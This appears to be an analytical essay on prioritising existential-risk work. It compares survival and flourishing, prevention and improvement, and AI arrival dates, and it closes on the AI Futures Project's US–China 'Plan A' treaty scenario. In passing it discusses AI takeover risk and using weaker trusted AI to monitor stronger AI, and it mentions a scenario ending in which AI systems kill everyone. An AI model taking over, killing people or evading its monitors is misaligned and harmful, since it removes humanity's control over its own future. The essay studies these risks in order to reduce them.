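MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be in either of two states. In the well-run state, flourishing is 19 percent and the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent. In the badly run state, flourishing is 1 percent and the risk is 38 percent. The averages are 10 and 20 percent, as in their original illustration. Now suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened if we had not averted it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the world is badly run becomes

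(0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.19 / 0.20 = 0.95

Expected flourishing falls to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 percent, so the rescue is worth about a fifth of what it seemed. The drop is slightly larger if we define F strictly, as flourishing given survival. Well-run worlds survive more often, so F starts at about 12 percent in this example, and the fall to 1.9 percent is more than sixfold.

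The penalty depends on the kind of danger. It applies in full to a project that removes the same share of the risk in both states, because nearly all the risk is in the badly run one. A project that removed one percentage point of risk from each state would be equally likely to save either, and the futures it saved would be worth the full 10 percent on average. Deflecting an asteroid is close to this, since asteroids are no more likely to hit badly run worlds. Preventing a world war mostly saves worlds prone to war. The funder should therefore consider which worlds each prevention project would save.

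Danger and value can also rise together. Nobody knows how much capability AI developers could get from a given amount of computing power. If they could get a lot, AI will become dangerous faster, but each unit of computing power could also create more value. Someone who averts a takeover should then expect a better future than if computing power yielded less capability. Forethought considers this argument weaker than the one about badly run worlds, though it admits that this is debatable.

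The rule of acting optimistically about the other factor applies here too. Suppose one prevention project lowers the risk by 3 points in the badly run state and does nothing in the well-run state, while another lowers it by 1 point in the well-run state only. Their expected gains are

0.5 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.00015 and 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.00095

The project for the well-run world is worth six times as much, although it prevents a third as many catastrophes. Similarly, someone who works on flourishing should plan for the worlds that are likely to survive.

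### When survival is unlikely

This last piece of advice is hard to follow if very few worlds survive. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, said at Tremlett's symposium that misaligned AI was about 90 percent likely to destroy the biosphere this century unless governments stopped its development. If S and F are both 0.1, a point of flourishing is worth the same as a point of survival. An extreme pessimist could still have reason to favour flourishing. If S were 1 percent, prevention could multiply expected value by at most 100, so a project that multiplied F by more than 100 would raise expected value more than any form of prevention.

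One critic of MacAskill accepts that arithmetic but doubts that anyone could use it. If survival is unlikely, the worlds that survive must have departed from the course we expect, perhaps because someone used AI to stage a coup, terrorists destroyed the data centres, or civilisation collapsed and lost most of its knowledge. We can learn little about such worlds from current trends and models, and they differ so much that a project that helps in one may do harm in another. For example, a funder might support a law that gives governments more power over AI companies. The law may improve the future if humanity survives because governments turned out to be unusually sensible, but it has strengthened the wrong people if humanity survives because governments blundered into a war that halted AI development. The law may also not have lasted through the upheaval that allowed humanity to survive.

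The objection is weaker if survival depends on a single chance event. Suppose one training run will decide whether we survive, and only 1 percent of its random starting points lead to a safe system. The surviving worlds then look just like the ones we expected, apart from the starting point. The critic thinks most people who are pessimistic about survival should expect the surviving worlds to be stranger than that, and this seems right for anyone whose pessimism comes from the general behaviour of governments and companies.

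The objection applies less to MacAskill's own goal than it would to a detailed plan. He wants to reach *viatopia*, his word for a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. It would have a very low risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views, and careful procedures for major decisions. A funder can work towards this without predicting much about the surviving world. But an institution built to protect careful decisions may be the first thing a coup destroys, so a pessimist still has good reason to prioritise prevention.

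### Constant danger and the value of a rescue

Even a successful rescue may buy little if the next catastrophe is not far off. The philosopher Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, examines this possibility with a simple model. Each century that humanity survives has a value v, and each brings the same risk r of extinction. Let W be the expected value of the future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, gains v, and then faces the same prospects again, so

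W = (1 − r)(v + W), which gives W = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent per century the future is worth only 4v, and at 0.1 percent it is worth 999v. Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of survival rises by fr. A world that survives gets v + W, which equals v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. A higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the future being protected, and the two effects cancel out. But a cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less to a pessimist. If v is the value of a century of human life, a cut of one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20 percent and 0.5v when it is 2 percent.

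Making later centuries more valuable than the present one raises the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. If the risk is 20 percent in every century and the first century is worth v, cutting the first century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v when the nth century is worth n times as much as the first, and 4.5v when it is worth n² times as much. If every century is worth v, cutting the risk by a tenth in all of them is worth only 5/9 of v.

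Thorstad argues against the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value, but his model also bears on the choice between prevention and improvement. If v is the value of one century, removing 1 percent of this century's 20 percent extinction risk is worth 0.01v. Making every future century 1 percent better is worth more, because 1 percent of the future's expected value of 4v is 0.04v. If the improvement lasts only for this century, it is worth slightly less than prevention, at 0.008v.

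### The time of perils

The usual reply is that the danger will not stay constant. On the *time of perils* hypothesis, risk is high now because people have acquired destructive technology faster than they have learned to manage it, but it will fall to a very low level if they survive this period. If the period lasts N centuries and the later risk is q per century, the value of removing a fraction f of this century's risk becomes

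fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q

The left-hand term covers the perilous centuries and can never exceed fv. The right-hand term multiplies three things: the chance fr that the effort makes the difference, the chance of surviving the remaining perilous centuries, and the value of the safe future after them. For a 10 percent cut in a risk of 20 percent, *High risk, low reward* gives these values:

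| Later risk per century | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1 percent | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01 percent | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Prevention can have enormous value, but only if the danger ends soon and risk is very low afterward. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 percent daily chance of dying for one weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person should do everything possible to survive, but the second will almost certainly die and would do better to make the time left as happy as possible.

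Thorstad doubts that the world will become safe in the way the hypothesis requires. If new technology made the present dangerous, newer technology could make the future worse. Greater international unity might make leaders care about all of humanity, but he calculates that this would raise the importance they give to extinction by a factor of 20 at most, far less than the hypothesis requires. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend much more on safety, reducing the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from technology, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it.

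He deliberately leaves out the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage its risks. A funder of AI safety has to consider it, because AI might either cause the catastrophe or end the danger.

Uncertainty also strengthens the case for prevention. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of lasting a billion years. Suppose the funder thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the risk falls to 0.01 percent after two centuries. That scenario, worth 160v in the table, still adds 16v to her estimate, which is 160 times the 0.1v she would get if the risk stayed constant. Thorstad's result therefore matters most to someone who is nearly sure that the danger will last.

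### Does an improvement last?

If the time of perils ends, the effects of preventing extinction may last longer than those of improving the future. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed out at Tremlett's symposium that extinction is permanent and that surviving the perilous period would also be a stable outcome, whereas changes to values and institutions may fade over the centuries. He thought the main exception would be *lock-in*, an event that makes some values, institutions or distribution of power effectively permanent.

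MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is considerably more likely than extinction. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely or keep a ruler alive, and settlers who hold a star system may be able to defend it against any attacker. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said much depends on what counts as lock-in.

In the original illustration, a point of flourishing is worth 8 times a point of survival, so the two are equally valuable if the improvement in flourishing has a one in eight chance of lasting. At S = 0.65 and F = 0.5, the required chance rises to 77 percent. Doubts about whether the improvement will last therefore matter much more to someone who thinks ordinary futures are half as good as the best than to someone who thinks they are nearly worthless by comparison.

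### Policies that change both factors

Some policies make humanity more likely to survive but make the future worse if it does. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a world in which small groups of terrorists could kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 percent less valuable.

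An exact version of the marginal rule separates the two effects. If a policy changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe from P to P′, and the value of the future without one from K to K′, then

ΔEV = (P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K)

With K set at 1, the world government gains 0.01 × 1 by preventing extinction and loses 1 × 0.05 by making the future worse, for a total of −0.04. It therefore does more harm than good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed, as a rule of thumb, that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Someone who followed that rule here would choose the world government.

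Bostrom's rule would work if almost all possible futures were either nearly worthless or about equally good, because then nobody could do much to improve a future that avoids catastrophe. He has suggested that sufficiently good civilisations might all converge on the best path over time. Forethought objects that an immortal dictator could steer the future towards almost any outcome, and might learn what is good without caring about it. It also argues that futures of middling value are likely because groups with different aims may divide the available resources. Uncertainty about which moral theory is right is a further reason to expect middling values, since futures that are about equally good on one theory may differ greatly on another.

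### Futures worse than extinction

The survival and flourishing model assumes that F is positive. If the average surviving future were worse than nothing, raising S would do harm. The most discussed danger of this kind is an *s-risk*, a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The model counts such futures as survival with terrible flourishing because their value is well below zero rather than close to it.

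F can be positive on average while some rescues still do harm. Suppose the badly run state in MacAskill and Trammell's example has a value of −5 percent instead of 1 percent. Flourishing given survival is then still positive, at about 9.7 percent. But a world that we have just saved is badly run with probability 0.95, and its expected value is

0.95 × (−5) + 0.05 × 19 = −3.8 percent

The break-even value for the badly run state is only −1 percent. In practice, this is a reason to prefer prevention projects that also make a surviving world less cruel, rather than a reason to allow catastrophes. A catastrophe would certainly kill people, whereas estimates of how bad a badly run future would be are very weak.

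Two people can agree about F and still have good reason to spend their money differently, because an average doesn't show how widely the values are spread. The table below gives three invented opinions, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 100. The last three columns show the gain from moving one percentage point of probability.

| Surviving futures | Average | From extinction to an average surviving future | From an ordinary future to the best one she expects | From the worst future to an ordinary one |
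|---|---|---|---|---|
| All worth 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 percent worth 2, 10 percent worth 100 | 11.8 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 80 percent worth 20, 10 percent worth 50, 10 percent worth −100 | 11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

Someone who holds the opinion in the top row should work on preventing extinction. The other two opinions have nearly the same average, but one favours work on reaching the best futures and the other on avoiding the worst. Each gain still has to be weighed against how hard it is to move that point of probability.

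People disagree about how much weight suffering should get. In unpublished work, MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness. He still suspects that pursuing good futures is more valuable than preventing s-risks, because he expects people to create suffering less often than they miss chances to create happiness, and because s-risks are so hard to reduce that many people who work on them now doubt they can tell what helps. The researcher and grantmaker Tyler John gives s-risks low priority because he expects suffering to be a very small part of what our descendants choose to produce. But he worries that the very best futures may matter less than the very worst, which would favour preventing s-risks.

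An AI takeover could be worse than human extinction even if it involved no suffering, because the AI might fill the reachable universe with worthless structures and displace alien civilisations that would have used the space well. A pandemic that killed every human would leave that space open to them. Forethought thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did so.

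A more radical view is that creating happy people does not make the world better, although creating miserable people makes it worse. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who leans toward this view, concludes that preventing extinction mainly benefits the billions of people already alive. If humanity survives, vastly more people could have good or bad lives, so he would prioritize improving that future.

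Mogensen argued against this view at Tremlett's symposium. With slightly different numbers, his argument compares four outcomes:

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | never exists | never exists |
| B | never exists | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | never exists |
| D | −2 | 7 | never exists |

B seems clearly better than A, because in B two people have good lives and nobody has a bad one. B and C are equally good, since each contains two people at the same level. D is better than C if we compare outcomes for a fixed group of people by their total welfare, which is 5 in D and 4 in C. D is therefore better than B, and so better than A. But the only difference between D and A is that D adds Ben, who is happy, and on St Jules's view that can't be an improvement. Anyone who holds this view has to reject one of the steps or deny that B is better than A.

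St Jules replied that the ranking of outcomes may depend on which ones are available. Mogensen doubted this, because an outcome can come about without anyone choosing it. If Mogensen is right, extinction also destroys the value of all the happy lives that would have followed, and preventing it regains much of its importance.

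## Should plans follow the likeliest arrival date of powerful AI or the one where effort counts most?

Preventing a takeover and improving the future both have to be done before AI becomes powerful enough to determine how things go, and nobody knows when that will be. A *timeline* is the date by which a stated level of AI capability arrives. A funder can treat each possible date as a separate future with its own probability and leverage. The likeliest date may not be the one where her effort would do the most good.

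### Two early models

The question goes back at least to *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord observed that people see distant threats poorly. Research done decades ahead may address the wrong danger or solve a problem that later tools would have made easier, which is a reason to wait. But some work is worth more when done early, such as correcting a mistaken strategy, acquiring skills, recruiting people, or starting research whose stages must be done in order. He thought specific research done now might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. Experts surveyed at the time gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, so Ord recommended about a decade of planning and growth, followed by most of the direct research.

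Cotton-Barratt added uncertainty about the date. He compared AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years of 2015, with AI that arrives "later", in the 50 years after that. With logarithmic returns, a unit of work is worth less the more work a problem will receive before its deadline, so

value of soon work / value of later work = (p_S/p_L) × (n_S/n_L) × (r_L/r_S)

Here p is the probability of each period, n is how relevant today's work will be when AI arrives, and r is the total work people will have done by then. A few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed the three ratios, and the median guesses give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By these guesses, a unit of work aimed at early AI was worth about three times as much as one aimed at later AI, although early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

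His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1 percent increase today is still a 1 percent increase when AI arrives. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives a ratio of 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes later work about 1.5 times as valuable as earlier work. The guesses varied so widely that the first model gives a ratio of 0.12 when all the lowest ones are combined and 153 when all the highest are.

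The "soon" period ends in 2035, and many people now think AI is at least as likely to arrive by then as in the following 50 years. If the two periods are equally likely and the other medians stay the same, the models give ratios of 15 and 3, so both favour planning for early AI.

### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

Cotton-Barratt's models include the chance of averting a catastrophe but not how good the future would be afterwards. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and MacAskill include both. They compare three dates by which AI systems might do all AI research without people: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

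In the 2027 scenario, a current American company probably leads and the world looks much as it does today. The *takeoff*, the period in which automated research leads to superintelligence, is probably fast. By 2035, AI has spread through the economy, and China has a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and the takeoff is probably slower.

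Let P be the chance of avoiding AI takeover, and V the value of the future without one. Effort can then have two kinds of impact:

takeover impact = ΔP × V

trajectory impact = ΔV × P

The forum copy of the note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* scores V from 0 (a future after a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). Pandemics and wars lower V on this scale, whereas in MacAskill and Trammell's model they could count against survival.

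Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is worth twice as much in a world where V is twice as high, but people who argue about which date offers the most leverage usually discuss only ΔP.

### How good would each future be?

Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all of V comes from the chance of a near-best future. They estimate that chance by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on avoiding takeover and on success in the rows above it.

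| Probability of | Taylor, 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or aggregation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
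| Published product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Extreme concentration means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. For 2027, Taylor assumes an 85 percent chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage over every rival, and a 22 percent risk of a coup if it does. Taylor also assumes a 10 percent chance that China gains such an advantage, and a 50 percent risk of extreme concentration if it does. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24 percent. For 2035, Taylor lowers the American coup risk to 10 percent but raises China's chance of a decisive advantage to 30 percent.

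The second row covers dangers such as wars and engineered pandemics. "Good enough" values are ones that would lead people to a near-best future if they reflected well. Reflection fails if, for example, people lock in their values too soon or harmful ideas corrupt their judgement. Aggregation fails if groups with different aims can't make bargains that would benefit them all.

A fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future if the other four go well, is set at 1 for every date. The products are therefore useful for comparing dates, but they don't measure how good the future will be.

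On Taylor's figures, a future without takeover is 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 times as valuable if AI research is automated by 2035 instead of 2027. On MacAskill's, it is 0.068/0.044 = 1.54 times as valuable. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore plan for the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by more than 1.29 points, or 1.54 on MacAskill's figures. This comparison does not yet account for how likely each date is.

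Nearly all of 2035's lead comes from the third and fourth rows. If those rows were the same for both dates, the ratios would fall to about 1.04 and 1.06. Those rows are also the weakest, since Taylor calls her numbers there "illegible guesses" and MacAskill was particularly unsure about the fourth. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14, and correcting this reduces 2035's advantage over 2045 from 93 percent to 75 percent.

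Taylor and MacAskill present the work as a rough note. Before they did the calculation, they expected the future to be better if AI arrived later, because early arrival seemed so chaotic. They had not fully appreciated how much more likely China is to lead if AI comes late. They now think they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. They consider including V more important than their estimates of it.

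### Putting the probabilities back

If an early date has probability q_E and a later one q_L, effort should go to the early date when

ΔP_E / ΔP_L > (q_L / q_E) × (V_L / V_E)

Estimates of these probabilities changed quickly in 2026. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts several times a year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates became slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected it soonest, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

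The change followed an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would change the main conclusion. In the same month, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts saying that superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

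Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The panel answered in April and May, before METR's estimate. Its definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals on 90 percent of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. AI might automate its own research well before it meets that definition.

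Ord's median arrival date is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. His *Broad timelines* (2026) gives about a one-in-five chance that such AI arrives within five years. That puts 0.2 of his probability before early 2031 and 0.3 between then and 2038, so the later period is 1.5 times as likely. If Forethought's values for 2027 and 2035 stand for these two periods, the break-even ratio is 1.5 × 1.29 = 1.9 on Taylor's figures and 1.5 × 1.54 = 2.3 on MacAskill's. Someone who shares Ord's forecast should therefore aim at the early period if she can cut takeover risk about twice as much there as in the later one.

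The table shows this case alongside two others. The first case is consistent with the AI Futures Project's forecast and the last with a median arrival date of 2050, but the exact probabilities in both are invented.

| Forecast | Before early 2031 | 2031 to 2038 | Break-even, Taylor | Break-even, MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Ord's | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
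| Late | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

Someone who could cut the risk three times as much in the early period as in the later one should plan for the early period under the first two forecasts but not the third. If she could cut the risk equally in either period, only the first forecast would favour planning for the early one. The disagreement about dates changes the threshold by a factor of eight, far more than the difference between Taylor's values and MacAskill's does.

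The kind of AI Ord describes would probably arrive after AI research is automated, so his figures understate the chance of early automation. The AI Futures Project's forecast, however, assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so anyone who thinks governments or companies may slow AI down should give the early period a lower probability.

Past accuracy gives some support to the forecasts of earlier arrival. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) had expected too little progress, while the leaders of AI companies had expected only slightly too much. But 18 months of progress can't show how many obstacles remain before AI can do research unaided.

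### Why early dates may offer more leverage

If powerful AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each unit of their work does more, assuming diminishing returns. Early AI is also easier to plan for. If it arrives by 2028, it will probably involve today's companies, the current American president and roughly today's technology, so researchers can test ideas on systems like the ones that will matter.

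Takeover is probably also more likely. Many safety plans use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones, which works less well if capabilities rise quickly. But Forethought points out that today's systems learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to align. People also can't always reduce a high risk. If a company will have superintelligence within months whatever anyone does, a researcher outside it may have almost no influence.

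Another advantage of aiming early is that people can change their plans if AI doesn't arrive by then. Suppose it is equally likely to come in five years or in ten, and a team does 10 units of work a year. If the team splits its first five years equally between the two cases, early AI gets 25 units of preparation and late AI gets 75, because the team spends the next five years on late AI alone. To prepare equally for both, the team has to spend all of the first five years on early AI. This assumes that preparation for late AI can wait.

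The deadline for safety work may also come before powerful AI does. A post from the newsletter Multiplier argues that people should plan for the date when the most important decisions about AI will be made, not the date when AI reaches some level of ability. A law or a company's safety plan may be hard to change by the time research is fully automated, so someone who expects automation in 2035 might need results much sooner.

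### Why late dates may offer more leverage

If powerful AI arrives late, the field's money, skills and staff can grow first. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates, resources would multiply by 2.1 to 6 from 2027 to 2035, and by 5.6 to 56 from 2027 to 2045.

Growth in the funder's resources helps less than these figures suggest if the rest of the field grows too. Suppose her resources and the whole field's both grow sixfold. With logarithmic returns, she has six times as much to spend, but each unit achieves a sixth as much, so she achieves the same as before. Growth favours late dates only if her resources grow faster than the field's, or if new opportunities keep returns from diminishing so quickly. Governments will probably spend more as the danger becomes clearer,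 which leaves less for her to do. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes from a model that funders should probably be spending more now.

A better reason to plan for a late arrival is that some work has to happen in sequence. A politician may need to hold a local office before a national one, and a student needs years of training before she can lead a research group. Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income, and by 2026 more than 10,000 people had joined. An AI safety community in China would also take years to build, and would matter most if China were leading by the time AI research is automated. A funder can't wait to start such projects until she learns that AI will arrive late, which weakens the argument that she can always change her plans.

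### Why a researcher and a funder may choose differently

Forethought expects skilled people to be scarcer than money if AI comes early. An experienced alignment researcher or policy adviser can start immediately. If we ignore how likely each date is, she should prefer 2027 if she could cut takeover risk by more than an extra 29 or 54 percent then, which is plausible. But a funder with tens of billions of dollars can't quickly turn the money into good projects, because new organisations need staff and new researchers need training.

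More time makes large sums easier to use, and a slow takeoff would make them easier still. Funders might then be able to pay for AI systems that match human safety researchers and remain under human control. Once one such system exists, it can be copied many times without recruiting or training anyone. Forethought therefore recommends that funders who want to prevent takeover concentrate on scenarios in which powerful AI arrives closer to 2035. But a funder who thinks it will probably arrive in 2027 has to weigh the low probability of 2035 against its high leverage.

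For trajectory impact, Forethought tentatively favours 2045. P is probably higher on later dates because the field will know more and the takeoff will be slower. It is unclear whether people could raise V by more on later dates. They would understand the problems better, but safety researchers now have influence because they work in or with the leading companies, and they would lose much of it if a government or a Chinese company took the lead.

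P, the chance of avoiding takeover, can't exceed 1, which limits how much it can favor late trajectory work. Suppose P is 0.7 if AI comes early and 0.9 if it comes late. That difference alone makes late work only 29 percent more valuable. If the early date has a probability of 0.6 and the late one 0.1, late work has to raise V by 4.7 times as much to break even (0.6 × 0.7 divided by 0.1 × 0.9). Forethought's preference for 2045 therefore suits someone who gives late dates a substantial probability.

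### Broad timelines

Ord thinks most people should stop choosing between short and long timelines. In *Broad timelines* he argues that when well-informed experts disagree this much, nobody should be confident that their side is right. His 80 percent interval for the arrival of powerful AI runs from 3 to 100 years. Many of the experts are also very uncertain. At the time, Kokotajlo thought 2028 the single likeliest year for AI that matches top human experts at nearly every mental task, but gave a 27 percent chance of its existing by then. Ord calculated that Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28 percent chance of arrival during the current presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later still. Planning only for the next term, because it is the likeliest, would ignore 65 percent of the probability.

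Kokotajlo has since moved to an earlier date, and Ord wrote before METR's estimate. Ord's argument from disagreement still applies, because forecasters who look at similar evidence remain decades apart. But it doesn't require giving every expert equal weight, and Todd's comparison is a reason to give less weight to those who have repeatedly underestimated progress.

Ord applies his view to the choice of projects. A book about AI risk takes about five years to have much effect, and he sees a one in five chance that AI will arrive first, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the expected value it would otherwise have had. In Robert Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord says that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 percent of its expected value. At a 50 percent loss, the project is still the better choice if it would otherwise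 do more than twice as much good as the best short project.

He also warns against plans that depend too much on present conditions. By 2035, different companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want. People who insisted that AI would transform the world by 2027 may have lost their credibility. He still wants governments to prepare much more for early AI, and compares them to a town beside a volcano that might erupt next year or in ten years. The town needs an evacuation plan now, but it should also start building lava defences.

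One commenter on *Broad timelines* agrees that the timing is very uncertain but thinks most people should still focus on early AI. He puts about a 25 percent chance on full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. He also expects work aimed at early AI to remain useful if AI comes late, but expects work aimed at late AI to be less useful if it comes early. For example, a new method for monitoring AI systems might still help in 2040, but a school programme that produces its first researchers in 2040 can't help if powerful AI arrives in 2028.

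Suppose a project aimed at early AI is worth 1 if AI comes early and 0.8 if it comes late, and one aimed at late AI is worth 1 if it comes late and 0.1 if it comes early. If early AI has a probability of 0.3, the projects are worth

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 and 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.73

The early project is worth more even though late AI is more than twice as likely, and it remains so unless the probability of early AI falls below about 18 percent. But this assumes the two projects are equally valuable when their timing is right. If the late project could found a new research field and do ten times as much good, it would be worth 7.3. So the commenter's argument is strong for people choosing between projects of similar size, but weak for someone with a rare chance at a large, slow project.

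Some early work does not carry over well to later years. A detailed agreement with today's leading company may be worthless if another company overtakes it, and a campaign that predicts disaster by a certain year can damage later campaigns. In the example above, projects like these would be worth much less than 0.8 if AI came late.

Fear of regret can distort the choice in either direction. In 2015, when early AI looked improbable, Cotton-Barratt worried that people would avoid preparing for it because the work would probably look wasted afterwards. Ord now sees people avoiding long projects because they imagine how foolish they will feel if AI arrives first. A project that had the highest expected value when someone chose it was the right choice even if events later make it useless.

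In Wiblin's interview, Ord proposes that people specialise, so that somebody prepares for each plausible date without everyone having to prepare for all of them. A researcher inside an AI company can work on systems due next year, while a young official with a good chance of reaching senior office in the 2030s stays in government. They can do this even if they agree on every probability, because their leverage differs. A large funder, by contrast, can pay for both kinds of work and has to decide how much each should get.

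## Should effort follow the best attainable policy or the likeliest one?

The funder's binding treaty was the best of her three futures and the least likely. People who plan for government action on AI also have to choose between working towards the policy they most want and making the best of the one they expect. The AI Futures Project has published a long scenario about each kind of policy.

### A forecast and a recommendation

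*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast that companies would race to automate AI research and governments wouldn't stop them. In one of its two endings, AI systems kill everyone. In the other, people slow down at the last moment and keep control, but very few of them hold power. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, compares the second ending to a desperate last throw, since it shows that survival is possible in theory but offers no strategy for achieving it.

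The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a course of action called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group doesn't expect this to happen but considers it "plausible enough to aim for". In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July, Kokotajlo says that only a few central policies in the scenario are recommendations, and that the rest is mostly a prediction of what would follow if governments adopted them.

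### The deal between the United States and China

In the scenario, the two countries make their deal in 2029. It bans the rapid self-improvement that would follow if AI systems took over AI research. It also requires companies to publish how they train their models, which lets outsiders check for danger and other companies and countries catch up. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power the other has built since the deal began.

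Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how. The governments take joint control of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They trace existing chips by checking customer records and finding the enormous data centres that hold most of them. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5 percent of them. The new and located chips all go into data centres that the other country's inspectors can monitor. A secret project could use the missing 1.5 percent, but the group calculates that such a project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

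Development stops for about six months while engineers install the monitoring equipment. It then resumes under a limit on capabilities that both countries raise together, and stops again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Even with these limits, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036 only 8 percent of Americans have paid work.

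Plan A is already a compromise between what is good and what is likely. Kokotajlo sympathizes with a complete shutdown, which the scenario calls Plan S, and thinks it might concentrate power even less than Plan A. He prefers Plan A because he doubts a shutdown would last. Alexander points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years. If a deal is likely to collapse eventually, the countries need to solve alignment before it does.

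According to 80,000 Hours, the people who wrote the scenario give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent. He thinks any major deal with China is unlikely, and that the requirement to publish all research is probably the least likely part.

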